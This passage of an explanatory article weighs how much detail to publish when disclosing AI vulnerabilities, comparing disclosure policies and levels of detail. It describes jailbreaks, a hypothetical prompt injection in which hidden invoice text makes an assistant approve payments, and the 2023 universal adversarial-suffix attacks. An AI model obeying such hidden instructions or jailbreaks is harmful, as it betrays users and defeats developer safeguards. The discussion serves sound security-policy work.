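# How much detail to publish when disclosing AI vulnerabilities

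## What a disclosure contains, and the six levels of detail

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security weakness in a product, usually its maker first and everyone else later. Security researchers and software companies have argued over it for decades, and the rules they arrived at deal mainly with timing. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and the public later, usually after a fix or a deadline. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything known about the flaw as early as possible. People who find weaknesses in artificial intelligence (AI) systems must also decide how much to say, and the rules about timing give little help with that. They can disclose anything from a one-line statement that a problem exists to the exact prompt or program that triggers it.

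An AI vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make an AI model or product do what its developer meant to prevent, or reveal what its developer meant to protect. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, uses a similar definition for software in general. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes it as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters a lot for AI because no developer can write down in advance everything that a chatbot should refuse. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, uses the wider term "flaw", which also covers breaches of safety policy, whether or not anyone meant harm. A chatbot that gives an honest user bad medical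 advice has a flaw in this sense, but not a vulnerability.

### Three kinds of weakness

Most of an AI product is conventional code, so some of its weaknesses are ordinary software flaws. Spring and colleagues give the example of a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and see no difficulty in handling such bugs under existing practice. The developer changes the code, and the flaw gets a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that identifies and briefly describes known software flaws.

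Weaknesses in a model's behaviour are harder to place. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving harmful help. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* attributes this weakness to the design of language models, which treat all instructions as legitimate and often have no way to tell the malicious ones apart. Models can also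 leak training data when someone gets them to repeat private text they memorised.

People confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, listed jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, which the software developer Willison called a misclassification. The distinction matters for disclosure because the victims differ. In a jailbreak, the person typing is the attacker, and ordinary users have little to defend. In a prompt injection, the user is the target and can act on a warning.

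People disagree about whether bad model behaviour counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) held that the ability to inject part of a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability". NVIDIA similarly treats memorisation and susceptibility to hostile inputs as inherent properties of models, which application builders must design around, much as a website has to clean up what visitors type before passing it to a database. When the CVE catalogue's AI working group ran a survey on the subject, it got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October of that year, the group was telling the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. Vendors mostly haven't taken a position. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 survey of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found only 46 that clarify how to report AI vulnerabilities.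 The most common approach was to leave existing policies unchanged.

The broad definition seems more useful for questions of detail, because someone with a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards must decide what to publish, whatever the vendor calls the prompt.

AI systems also find flaws in other software. A bug in a web browser is not an AI vulnerability just because a model discovered it, but some of the newest rules on detail exist because of such bugs. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ), warns network defenders that leading models can now discover them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial, lets AI companies assign catalogue numbers to flaws they find in other people's products. In return, the companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding,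 and notify the supplier before going public.

### When, how much and to whom

A disclosure involves a finder, who discovers the weakness, and a developer, who can address it. A coordinator may also pass reports from finders to every company concerned, as CERT/CC has done for software since 1988. Users run the product and bear much of the risk. The public is everyone else, including other researchers and attackers, and anything published is available to both.

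One company can hold several of these roles. An AI company is the developer when someone jailbreaks its model, and the finder when its model finds a bug in someone else's code. There may also be a dozen developers, because one jailbreak can work on many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues point out that organisations which receive AI flaw reports don't share them by default, so the finder has to contact each affected company separately.

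The finder then has to decide when to publish, how much to reveal, and to whom. These decisions are separate, and a deadline settles only the first, but people tend to confuse them because the word "disclose" covers all three. A researcher might send the developer a complete attack on the first day, give a government agency a summary in the second week, and publish two paragraphs three months later.

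Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat how much to disclose, when, and to whom as separate questions in their proposal for the confidentiality agreements that AI companies impose on outside testers. They propose that the agreements keep full prompts and harmful model outputs private but let testers describe their work at a high level once there is a fix or a reasonable period has passed. Testers would also remain free to notify governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness.

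### The scale, and one example taken through it

"How much" needs a finer measure than "full" or "partial". The scale below is this reference's own device and not an industry standard.

| Level | Name | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commitment | Proof that the finder had written up a finding by a certain date |
| 1 | Notice | The name of the product and the fact that it has a weakness |
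| 2 | Description | The kind of weakness, and what an attacker could achieve with it |
| 3 | Mechanism | The reason the weakness exists |
| 4 | Redacted example | A record of a real attack, minus the parts that make it work |
| 5 | Working attack | The prompt, code or data that reproduces the attack |

Deskhand, an invented office assistant, reads suppliers' invoices and prepares them for payment. A researcher discovers that it follows instructions hidden in the invoices where no person would notice them. A supplier could use this to have an invoice marked as approved, for instance. She tests this harmlessly by hiding an instruction to end the summary with a verse about the sea, and Deskhand adds the verse.

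At level 0 she would publish something like this, next to a hash commitment (a short code that she computes from her write-up):

> I have found a weakness in an office product, and I can later use this code to show that I have not changed my account of it since today.

Almost nobody can use a disclosure with this little detail. Attackers don't learn where to look, users can't protect themselves, and the developer can't fix the vulnerability unless the finder has also reported it privately. Apart from the finder, it helps only other researchers, who can check her claim to priority once the full account is published.

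A level 1 notice names the product:

> Deskhand has a security weakness, which I have reported to its developer.

Users can now decide whether to keep using Deskhand, but they cannot tell whether it puts their payments or their passwords at risk. The developer comes under some pressure to respond, but if it learned of the problem only from this sentence, it would not know which part of the product to examine. Attackers and other researchers both gain a reason to examine Deskhand before rival products.

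Level 2 makes the warning usable:

> Deskhand before version 4.2 can obey instructions that a supplier has hidden in an invoice, and may mark the invoice as approved as a result.

A firm that pays only three long-standing suppliers may decide to wait for the update, while one that takes invoices from strangers can put a person back in charge of approvals that afternoon. The developer knows which feature to examine but may be unable to reproduce the problem. Another researcher can classify the weakness and try the same idea on competing products, but has to take the finding on trust. An attacker learns the type of attack and the entry point, and can start trying techniques that are already public. One of the main disagreements between people who want more detail and people who want less is how much this helps the attacker.

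Most CVE records give about this much detail, and even for software they leave users with work to do. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether a given organisation should deal with it first. Weaknesses in AI models may have no record at all. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers, where people use most of its models. AI users therefore often can't count on the short public description that software users can expect by default.

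The level 3 sentence explains why:

> Deskhand converts each invoice to plain text, including text too small or faint for a person to see. It then passes that text to the model together with the user's request, without marking which is which.

This is probably the most useful sentence of the four for people who build things. It lets Deskhand's developer fix the cause, when otherwise the developer might block only the trick the researcher tried. Makers of other assistants can check whether their products handle documents the same way, and other researchers can test whether the explanation is right. A user with some technical skill can devise a workaround, such as stripping invisible text from invoices before Deskhand processes them. But an attacker can also skip the investigation and only has to find wording that the model will follow, which may take an afternoon or weeks, depending on the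 product's other safeguards.

At level 4 the researcher would add a demonstration with its working parts removed. She might publish a picture of her test invoice with the hidden line blacked out, next to Deskhand's summary and its verse about the sea. Readers would then have some evidence beyond her word that the attack succeeded. Another researcher could judge whether the output supports her claim, but could not rerun the test. The developer could recognise the symptom in its own logs. Users would learn little beyond the level 2 sentence, though they might have more reason to take it seriously. An attacker could use the picture as a partial template, because it shows the position and rough length of the missing text.

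Redacting a jailbreak means blacking out both the prompt and the model's answer, because the answer may be just as dangerous. A redacted example is good evidence, but the recipient may still not act on it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

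Level 5 would add the invoice file, including its hidden text, along with the version of Deskhand and the settings she used. In software, this is called an exploit. Anyone could run the attack without understanding it. The developer could run it before and after the repair to check that the repair works, customers could try it on a test copy, and researchers could measure how often it succeeds and against which products. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores "discoverability", how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, separately from "ease of weaponization", the effort needed to turn a known technique into a running attack. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, and a ready-made file also reduces the effort needed to use it.

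More detail does not always help developers. At the CVE Program's forum, Stig Palmquist, discussing the burden on open-source maintainers, asked for reports with the minimum detail necessary to understand and reproduce the issue, since long AI-generated submissions make real findings harder to assess. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, how the finder reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. These details are very useful to a developer and of little use to an attacker, so a private report can be at level 5 and still lack what the developer needs most.

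Real disclosures mix levels, sometimes within a sentence. One record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, from August 2026, concerns a set of Amazon tools for building AI agents. Its summary gives the consequence (level 2), which is that an outsider might run code on the machine hosting the agent. It also gives part of the mechanism by indicating how a crafted prompt gets around a step that asks for human consent. The level can also differ by reader. A GitLab record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing shows anyone which versions have a prompt-injection weakness, but only people with permission can open the links to the technical report and the exploit.

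Advice on protection is not part of the scale, and a finder can publish it at any level. Advice to have a person approve every payment that Deskhand prepares could accompany either the bare notice or the working attack. The Amazon record ends with advice to upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later, and the CVE Program's pilot recommends that AI companies also describe mitigations for people who cannot update immediately. Advice can itself reveal details of the vulnerability. A warning to strip invisible text from invoices would bring a level 1 notice close to level 3, whereas the advice to have a person approve payments reveals only that payments are at risk.

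## The view that a deadline settles the matter

Many people in software security would say that a good deadline makes most of these distinctions unnecessary. The finder gives the developer a fixed period to fix the flaw, keeps it private during that time, and then publishes the whole report. Nobody has to decide which details are too dangerous to publish, because the developer has had a chance to make them harmless.

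Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days before publishing a flaw. According to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*, many other security teams model their policies on Project Zero's. Facebook's researchers were among those who followed the team's lead after it made publication at 90 days automatic in 2020.

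The main argument for a deadline is that developers fix things faster when they know the date. Google Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had previously let developers set the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never arrived. Developers have mostly met the deadline. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day limit and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch. One company's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

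These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group, and software companies might have sped up over those years anyway. Project Zero also understands that some companies prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported. The general claim does have some outside support. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and others as evidence that third-party disclosure greatly speeds up companies' patches.

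Speed matters because attackers look for the same flaws. If only the finder and the developer knew about a bug, the developer could take its time fixing it. Project Zero can't tell in any given case whether an attacker found the bug first, but it believes this happens often enough that a quiet, slow repair leaves users exposed.

A fixed date also applies to everyone equally. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors for which it allowed 216 days. Google's own products don't seem to get special treatment either. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public tracker updated on 3 November 2026, lists six flaws whose deadlines have passed without a fix, five of them in Google's Android system or Pixel phones.

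The best argument for a deadline is probably that anyone can check whether 90 days have passed, which leaves little room for dispute. If a finder and a developer must agree on a level of detail instead, they can argue over each paragraph, and the developer has an interest in claiming that every paragraph is dangerous.

### From the report to the advisory

Coordinated disclosure involves several disclosures to different readers, and the level of detail changes during the process. Suppose the researcher who found Deskhand's weakness follows Project Zero's timetable.

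1. On 1 March she sends Deskhand's developer everything she has, including the invoice file, the version she tested and her settings. This is a working attack (level 5) with a single reader. She also states when she will publish.
2. Around 8 March she announces that she has reported a flaw in Deskhand, and gives the date on which the deadline expires. Project Zero added this step in 2025.
3. The developer reproduces the attack, decides whether it counts as a vulnerability and rates its severity. If the developer doesn't reply, or if other companies' assistants have the same weakness, she can bring in CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues credit its guide with procedures for cases with several developers that the security community has widely adopted.
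4. The developer writes a fix and she checks it. Project Zero's researchers have several times found that a first patch was incomplete or created a new vulnerability.
5. On 20 April the developer releases version 4.2 with an advisory, a public notice that tells users which versions have the flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how to update. This is roughly a description (level 2).
6. On 20 May, 30 days after the fix, she publishes her own report.

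If the developer has no fix by 30 May, she publishes on that day. She can wait longer if the developer commits to releasing one within the next 14 days. If the fix comes out during that extension, the usual 30 days for users to install it still run from the original deadline, so she publishes her report by 29 June at the latest.

She can read all of these dates off the timetable, but it doesn't specify whether her 20 May report should include the invoice file, a picture of the file with the hidden line blacked out, or only an explanation of how Deskhand handles text.

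### What Project Zero publishes on the day

Project Zero releases everything together. At first, only team members can open a report in its tracker. On the disclosure date, the team makes the technical description public and releases proof-of-concept code, a program that demonstrates the flaw.

Project Zero defends publishing at the deadline even for flaws that have no patch yet, arguing that publishing a small number of them makes no meaningful difference to what attackers can do. A typical report covers one flaw, while a real attack usually needs a chain of several. Anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have built a similar attack from other bugs. The demonstration code also tends to need substantial further work before it could cause harm, and a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. The team says it sees no substantial difference in opportunistic attacks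 between flaws it published at the deadline and those it published after a patch.

This seems reasonable for the flaws that Project Zero mostly reports, but it works much less well for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Project Zero observes that opportunistic attackers prefer to wait for published bugs that need little extra work, such as design flaws and logic errors. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may need none, since a reader can paste it in. Deskhand's invoice is similar, because a crooked supplier would only have to change the hidden instruction.

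So the case for ignoring detail depends on it taking a lot of work to turn the published report into a usable attack. Where that is true, the finder can publish everything at the deadline with little added harm. But with a working jailbreak, the choice between explaining the mechanism and printing the prompt could easily matter more than an extra month's delay.

People have raised a version of this worry about ordinary software. Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, acknowledged concerns that releasing technical details quickly leads to opportunistic attacks, but held that the benefits to defenders were greater. Under the policy it adopted that year, the team waits another 30 days to publish the details if a developer fixes the flaw in time, so that users can install the patch.

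The team did add a rule about detail in July 2025. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publicly announces that it has reported a flaw about a week after reporting it. Under the policy, the notice lists the company or open-source project that received the report, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. The team holds back technical details, demonstration code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It is a bare notice (level 1) on the six-level scale.

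The notices are mainly for companies that build products out of other companies' components. A phone maker may depend on a chip supplier's driver, for example, and a fix for the driver doesn't protect the phone's owner until the phone maker ships it. Willis hoped early notice would get the two companies talking sooner. Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, adopted the same trial for its reports, so the rule already covers some flaws that AI finds.

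The trial was still running in November 2026, and the tracker suggests that a series of notices can reveal more than a single one. Of the 44 open entries on 3 November, 25 name Apple as the recipient and "Image Codecs" (the code that reads image files) as the product. Someone who reads them together learns that skilled researchers keep finding flaws in one component, which is quite a good hint about where to look. Project Zero had earlier argued that saying "I just reported a vulnerability in the Android media server" gives an attacker nothing of material use, because all complex software has vulnerabilities. That is persuasive for one notice, but the tracker suggests that a finder should also consider what a series reveals. Nobody seems to have shown that an attacker used the tracker this way, and Apple's image code may already have been an obvious target.

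So far there is less evidence of a benefit. Willis wanted the data to show how long a fix takes to reach a user's device, but for most of the fixed flaws, the tracker's entry for the first protected device is "Unknown".

### Anthropic's "details" and "full technical details"

AI companies now have to write such policies for the flaws their own models find. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company uses Claude to find in open-source software, and in closed-source software whose owners have authorised the research. Its goals for speed are more ambitious than those in Project Zero's policy, and it separates two levels of detail without defining either.

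For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to "share details publicly with defenders" after 30 days if the flaw has critical or high severity, and after 45 days otherwise. It can share them sooner if a patch comes out first. The deadline for flaws reported before 2027 stays at 90 days. Separately, Anthropic commits to generally waiting 30 days after a patch before it publishes "full technical details".

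Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027 and the developer releases a patch on 14 January. Anthropic would then aim to share details on 14 January and full technical details on about 13 February. For the month in between, defenders would have only partial information. They might get a description of what the flaw allows, an explanation of its cause, or a pattern that helps them spot attacks. All of these count as "details", but they differ a lot in how much they help an attacker.

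If there is no patch, the details are still due on 3 February, but the policy sets no date for full technical details, because the wait for those starts only when a patch appears. Anthropic might publish everything on 3 February, as Project Zero would at its deadline, or it might withhold the exploit until the flaw is fixed. The policy allows either, even though users most need to know when they have no update to install.

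The phrase "publicly with defenders" is also hard to interpret, because attackers can read anything Anthropic publishes. If Anthropic shares information only with defenders, the disclosure isn't public, and the policy would need to say who counts as a defender and how Anthropic checks.

The best clue to the intended meaning is Anthropic's reason for the wait: to let users install the fix before "detailed exploitation information" is public. This suggests that full technical details include a working exploit or something close to one, and that the earlier details leave it out. It remains unclear whether an explanation of the mechanism (level 3) belongs with the earlier details or the full ones.

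In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a post for the security-data company VulnCheck, Garrity complained about an earlier version of the policy. That version set the release of details at 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first, and elsewhere set a general wait of 45 days after a patch before full technical details were published. Garrity wrote that the two statements appeared to contradict each other, and that the extensions and exceptions made the real timetable harder to follow. He also noted that ten findings in Anthropic's public ledger had passed 90 days without being revealed.

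"Contradiction" is probably too strong a word. The statements are compatible if "details" and "full technical details" refer to different levels of detail, as the word "full" suggests. But an experienced reader of such policies read them as two rules about the same thing, which is good evidence that the distinction needs explaining. Anthropic's newer text has different numbers but the same two phrases.

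The table sets the two organisations' rules side by side, leaving out extensions and the shorter deadlines for flaws that attackers are already using.

| Policy | First public notice | Date for details | Rule on exploit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, before the 2025 trial | None by default | 30 days after a fix, if the fix arrives within 90 days; otherwise day 90 | No separate date |
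| Google Project Zero, during the trial | About a week after the report | As before | None in the early notice; no separate date afterwards |
| Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027 | No date set | "Details" on day 90 or when a patch appears, whichever is earlier; "full technical details" generally 45 days after a patch | No separate rule |
| Anthropic, flaws reported from 2027 | No date set | "Details" on day 30 or 45, depending on severity, or when a patch appears if that is earlier; "full technical details" generally 30 days after a patch | No separate rule |

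Anthropic's policy also makes its deadlines less predictable. The company may grant a 14-day extension to a developer who is making progress. It may lengthen the wait after a patch when the fix is hard to install or the flaw is unusually widespread, and shorten it when early publication would help defenders stop an attack. It generally accepts the developer's view of how severe a flaw is, which can move the deadline from day 30 to day 45. Each of these provisions is sensible on its own, and a company whose models find flaws in large numbers has good reason to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers. But outsiders can no longer work out the publication date by counting days, which was the main advantage of a deadline over a judgement about detail.

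### Reporting schemes built for AI

Neither of these policies was designed for jailbreaks. The two most developed schemes made specifically for AI flaws set out carefully what a finder should tell the developer, but they give much less guidance on what the public should see.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for machine-learning models. The developer first publishes a document setting out what the model is for and what its known limits are. Anyone can then report behaviour that conflicts with this document. Their report template asks for:

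- the developer, the system and the person reporting
- a description of the flaw, including whether it is a one-off or systematic error
- a reference to the developer's document
- a set of samples, meaning inputs that trigger the behaviour and outputs that the model should not have produced

The developer checks that the samples support the claim and then decides whether the behaviour violates the model's stated purpose and scope. A finder who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues argue that in ordinary software disclosure, a finder's only recourse after a rejection is to go public and campaign for recognition. The panel could therefore remove one reason to publish a lot of detail early, which is to embarrass a developer into taking a report seriously.

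For a jailbreak, though, the samples include the working attack and any dangerous text the model produced. Cattell and colleagues want the developer to keep the samples and rerun them from time to time, in case a later version of the model brings the flaw back. This is a good private use for a working attack, but they give the panel no guidance on how much to publish when it decides that an issue deserves public disclosure. When a developer submits its own data to dispute a report, the panel and the developer can judge whether that data is too sensitive to show the finder, but the scheme has no matching provision for the finder's prompts. The plan for a trial of the scheme at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference was to publish all the data.

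Longpre and colleagues come closer to a rule with FLARE-AI, their shared reporting form. Its broad scope builds on earlier work by Longpre and others on disclosing AI flaws (2025). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found very little agreement about what a report should contain. OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Nine of the 12 systems have some way to make an issue public, but only CERT/CC's form and one of Google's include a question about whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients consider this information critical for deciding what to deal with first.

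FLARE-AI requires six core fields: who is reporting, which system has the flaw, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Reproduction steps and evidence files are optional. This is partly a compromise, since finders told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted a short form and recipients wanted a thorough one. It also lets a finder file a complete report without handing over a working attack, and so send it to more recipients with less risk.

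Longpre and colleagues also distinguish between recipients. Their access controls give incident databases "public information" and developers "full technical details". That is the right kind of rule, but they don't list which fields belong to which category. Their own sample report shows why the obvious reading, that the description is public and the reproduction steps are private, might not work. The report concerns a technique for extracting part of a commercial model's internal parameters, and its description names the features of the developer's interface that the attack exploited. A database that published the description without the reproduction steps would still publish much of the mechanism (level 3).

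The sample report also contains a disclosure plan, which has entries for whether the finder intends to publish, how soon, and through which channels, but not for how much detail.

FLARE-AI does have one strict rule about content. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, the form rejects it and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. A reporting scheme can therefore enforce a limit on detail when everyone agrees on the category. Nobody has yet drawn an equally clear line around prompts that produce, say, instructions for a weapon. Such a line may come later. Longpre and colleagues report that standards bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are still developing standards for reporting AI flaws.

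### When the developer won't accept the report

All of these procedures depend on a developer receiving the report and treating it as a security problem. With AI weaknesses, that often doesn't happen. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* surveyed 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities anywhere in their policies. Of the policies that did, 65% committed to response times and 56% gave guidelines on disclosure, so even with these vendors a finder is somewhat more likely to learn when to expect a reply than what she may publish.

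Of the eleven policies that named jailbreaks, only three accepted them as eligible vulnerabilities. Policies accepted prompt injection more often, with ten including it and four excluding it, presumably because it can harm someone other than the person typing. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Some vendors take reports of excluded problems through a separate channel, but exclusion from a bug-bounty programme still leaves the finder without an agreed process. A weakness that the developer may never fully fix also has no patch from which to count 30 days.

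When a developer declines to fix a reported bug, Project Zero stops treating it as a vulnerability and immediately publishes the technical details, with a note on the developer's response. For ordinary software this is a clever incentive, because a company that wrongly dismisses a serious flaw loses its 90 days to fix it, and Project Zero believes that companies now assess its reports more carefully as a result. If a finder applied the same rule to a universal jailbreak that the developer had declared out of scope, she would publish the prompt on the day of the rejection, while it still worked.

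## The case for publishing the working attack

Supporters of full disclosure would let a finder publish the working attack (level 5) without waiting for the developer's rejection or a deadline. Locksmiths had the same dispute in the nineteenth century over whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade or reveal them to the public.

### Why a description was not enough

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, made the argument for software in economic terms. A flaw is an externality for the company that sells the product, because it mostly harms the product's users. The company treats flaws as a public-relations problem and has little reason to spend money on one that nobody has heard of. Customers who want patches therefore have to make the public-relations problem worse.

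In Schneier's short history of disclosure, companies started fixing flaws only once researchers published complete details. Researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened legal action. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and companies dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". Eventually a hacker would build an exploit, and the company would rush out a patch and blame the hacker. A company can deny a description (level 2), but customers who can run the attack themselves will find the denial much less convincing.

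At the 2006 Black Hat conference, Dave Maynor and Jon Ellch tried to prove that an attack worked without giving it away, by showing a video in which they took over an Apple laptop in less than a minute. In *Faux Disclosure*, Schneier (2006) recommended an essay that used that term for disclosing a vulnerability "without really disclosing it". The video was roughly a redacted example (level 4), since viewers could watch the attack but not run it.

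Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, complained of "information anarchy" and asked researchers to keep the details of flaws to themselves. Schneier (2001) reported this in his reply, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. In a 2007 essay, Schneier argues that secrecy depends on the false assumptions that attackers can't find flaws on their own and that companies will spend money on fixing secret ones. If he is right about both, withholding the details does little to hinder attackers and leaves users without patches.

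Critics disputed who benefits from full disclosure. Rich (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, objected to "no-knock" disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything before telling the developer. Most users lack the time or skill to protect themselves, so they still need the developer's fix, and Rich thought the details helped attackers more than users. According to a notice on the Bugtraq mailing list, *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (smcalearney, 2007), Marcus Ranum argued that disclosure was a marketing ploy and had succeeded only in creating a "grey-market economy in exploits". His argument appeared in a companion piece to Schneier's essay.

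Schneier gives no figures for his history. Project Zero's record supports part of it, because developers fixed flaws faster once they faced a deadline. But Project Zero kept the flaws private for 90 days first, so its record supports a credible threat to publish much more strongly than it supports publishing without warning.

Schneier seems to accept this. He calls the private head start a good idea, but says it works only while full disclosure remains a threat. In *Oracle and "Responsible Disclosure"* (2018), he called it "the best solution we have" while discussing a researcher who had published an unpatched Oracle flaw because the company had a history of ignoring vulnerabilities and harassing researchers. So he treats immediate publication mainly as a penalty for developers who break the bargain, a more moderate position than the title of his essay suggests.

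The threat of publication works only if researchers are free to publish. Courts in the Netherlands and Boston considered whether researchers could reveal the details of a fare-card flaw that let people ride the subway free. *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (Schneier, 2008) argues that the Dutch court was right to allow it and accuses the American court of prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication.

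### The Full Disclosure mailing list

Len Rose started the Full Disclosure mailing list in July 2002 because many people felt that Bugtraq had "changed for the worse". He wanted everyone, not only insiders, to have the information they needed. The list was lightly moderated, so someone who found a flaw could easily tell customers, developers and attackers at once. Posts over the following decade included an attack on a popular web server and the history of an Oracle bug that was probably 13 years old.

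In March 2014 John Cartwright, who had taken over the Full Disclosure mailing list, closed it after a security researcher asked him to delete a large amount of material and threatened legal action. Cartwright had always expected such a demand to come from a software company. A new administrator, Fyodor, restarted the list later that month. Full disclosure therefore also depends on someone willing to accept the legal risk of running such a list.

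### How machine-learning researchers arrived at the same practice

Machine-learning researchers also tend to publish complete attacks without warning anyone, a habit Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification paradigm". Their account suggests that researchers did this because there was often nobody to notify; distrust of vendors had little to do with it.

Spring and colleagues' main example is gradient descent, a standard procedure for training neural networks. CERT/CC has published a note warning that attackers can force classifiers trained this way to make arbitrary mistakes. No company or standards body owns the procedure, and nobody keeps a list of the products that use it. The closest equivalent to a vendor would be the original researchers, who are poorly suited to maintaining it. Spring and colleagues expect that if CERT/CC gave the weakness a catalogue number, the people who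 found it would be confused, since they had made it public years earlier.

Publishing working attacks was probably fairly harmless while the attacks stayed academic. To keep the mathematics manageable, much of the research assumed that an attacker could make only small changes to an input. Spring and colleagues doubt that real attackers would limit themselves in that way. Publication was also useful. Researchers quickly showed that most of the advice on defending these systems was inadequate, which would have been difficult if they had kept their attacks private.

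Spring and colleagues predicted in 2020 that this habit would conflict with coordinated disclosure as soon as it affected a widely used product. A researcher could post an attack overnight, and the product's maker would learn of it at the same time as everyone else. They declined to guess how the conflict would end.

### The attack strings of July 2023

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, a group of academics had been attacking an openly available chatbot from Meta when one of them, Zifan Wang, tried the attack on ChatGPT and, to their surprise, it worked. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) then showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that they could automatically produce strings of characters that, when added to a request, made several companies' chatbots give answers they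 would normally refuse to give.

The researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before publishing, but only "earlier in the week" (Metz 2023, New York Times), so the companies had at most a few days' notice.

Zou and colleagues thought it right to disclose the work "in full". They released the method, the code and a website with real examples, but they left the full prompts out of the paper to reduce harm and chose website examples that they judged relatively harmless. Metz reports that they also held back some of the strings to prevent widespread misuse. His article printed one of the strings they had revealed. Schneier (2023) also printed one in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* and noted that it worked on a version of ChatGPT.

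They defended the release by arguing that the techniques were straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team that wanted harmful output would eventually find them. They also considered the added harm small "for the time being", because people were already sharing hand-written jailbreaks. They expected the risks to grow as companies built systems that act on their own, and hoped publication would make those risks clear beforehand.

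Anyone can paste a string into a chatbot, but running research code takes some technical skill. Withholding some strings may therefore make sense even when the released code can produce a virtually unlimited supply of new ones. The difference in skill shrank over time. Zou and colleagues added a demonstration notebook to the code page about three weeks after the paper came out, and a year later they announced a version that was fast and easy to use.

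The code can also give defenders a steady supply of attacks, which a single string can't. Developers need that supply to train a model on attacks against itself, which Zou and colleagues considered the most effective known way to make a model robust. Matt Fredrikson, another co-author, told Carnegie Mellon University that understanding how to mount such attacks is often the first step towards a strong defence.

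The companies blocked the published strings but found no general way to block such attacks. Knight (2023) reported in Wired that Zico Kolter, also an author, had sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. "We have thousands of these," Kolter said. He later said that some models had safeguards against certain attacks, but that he still considered the weakness inherent in how the models work. Schneier doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against this type of attack.

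Publicity therefore produced a quick response, as Schneier's theory predicts, but not a fix, because nobody knew how to build one. Schneier also worried that people would use the finding to argue against open-source models, because the researchers had developed their attacks on those models. He called this a terrible argument, since what researchers learn by inspecting open systems is essential for protecting closed ones.

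### Publishing the testing tools

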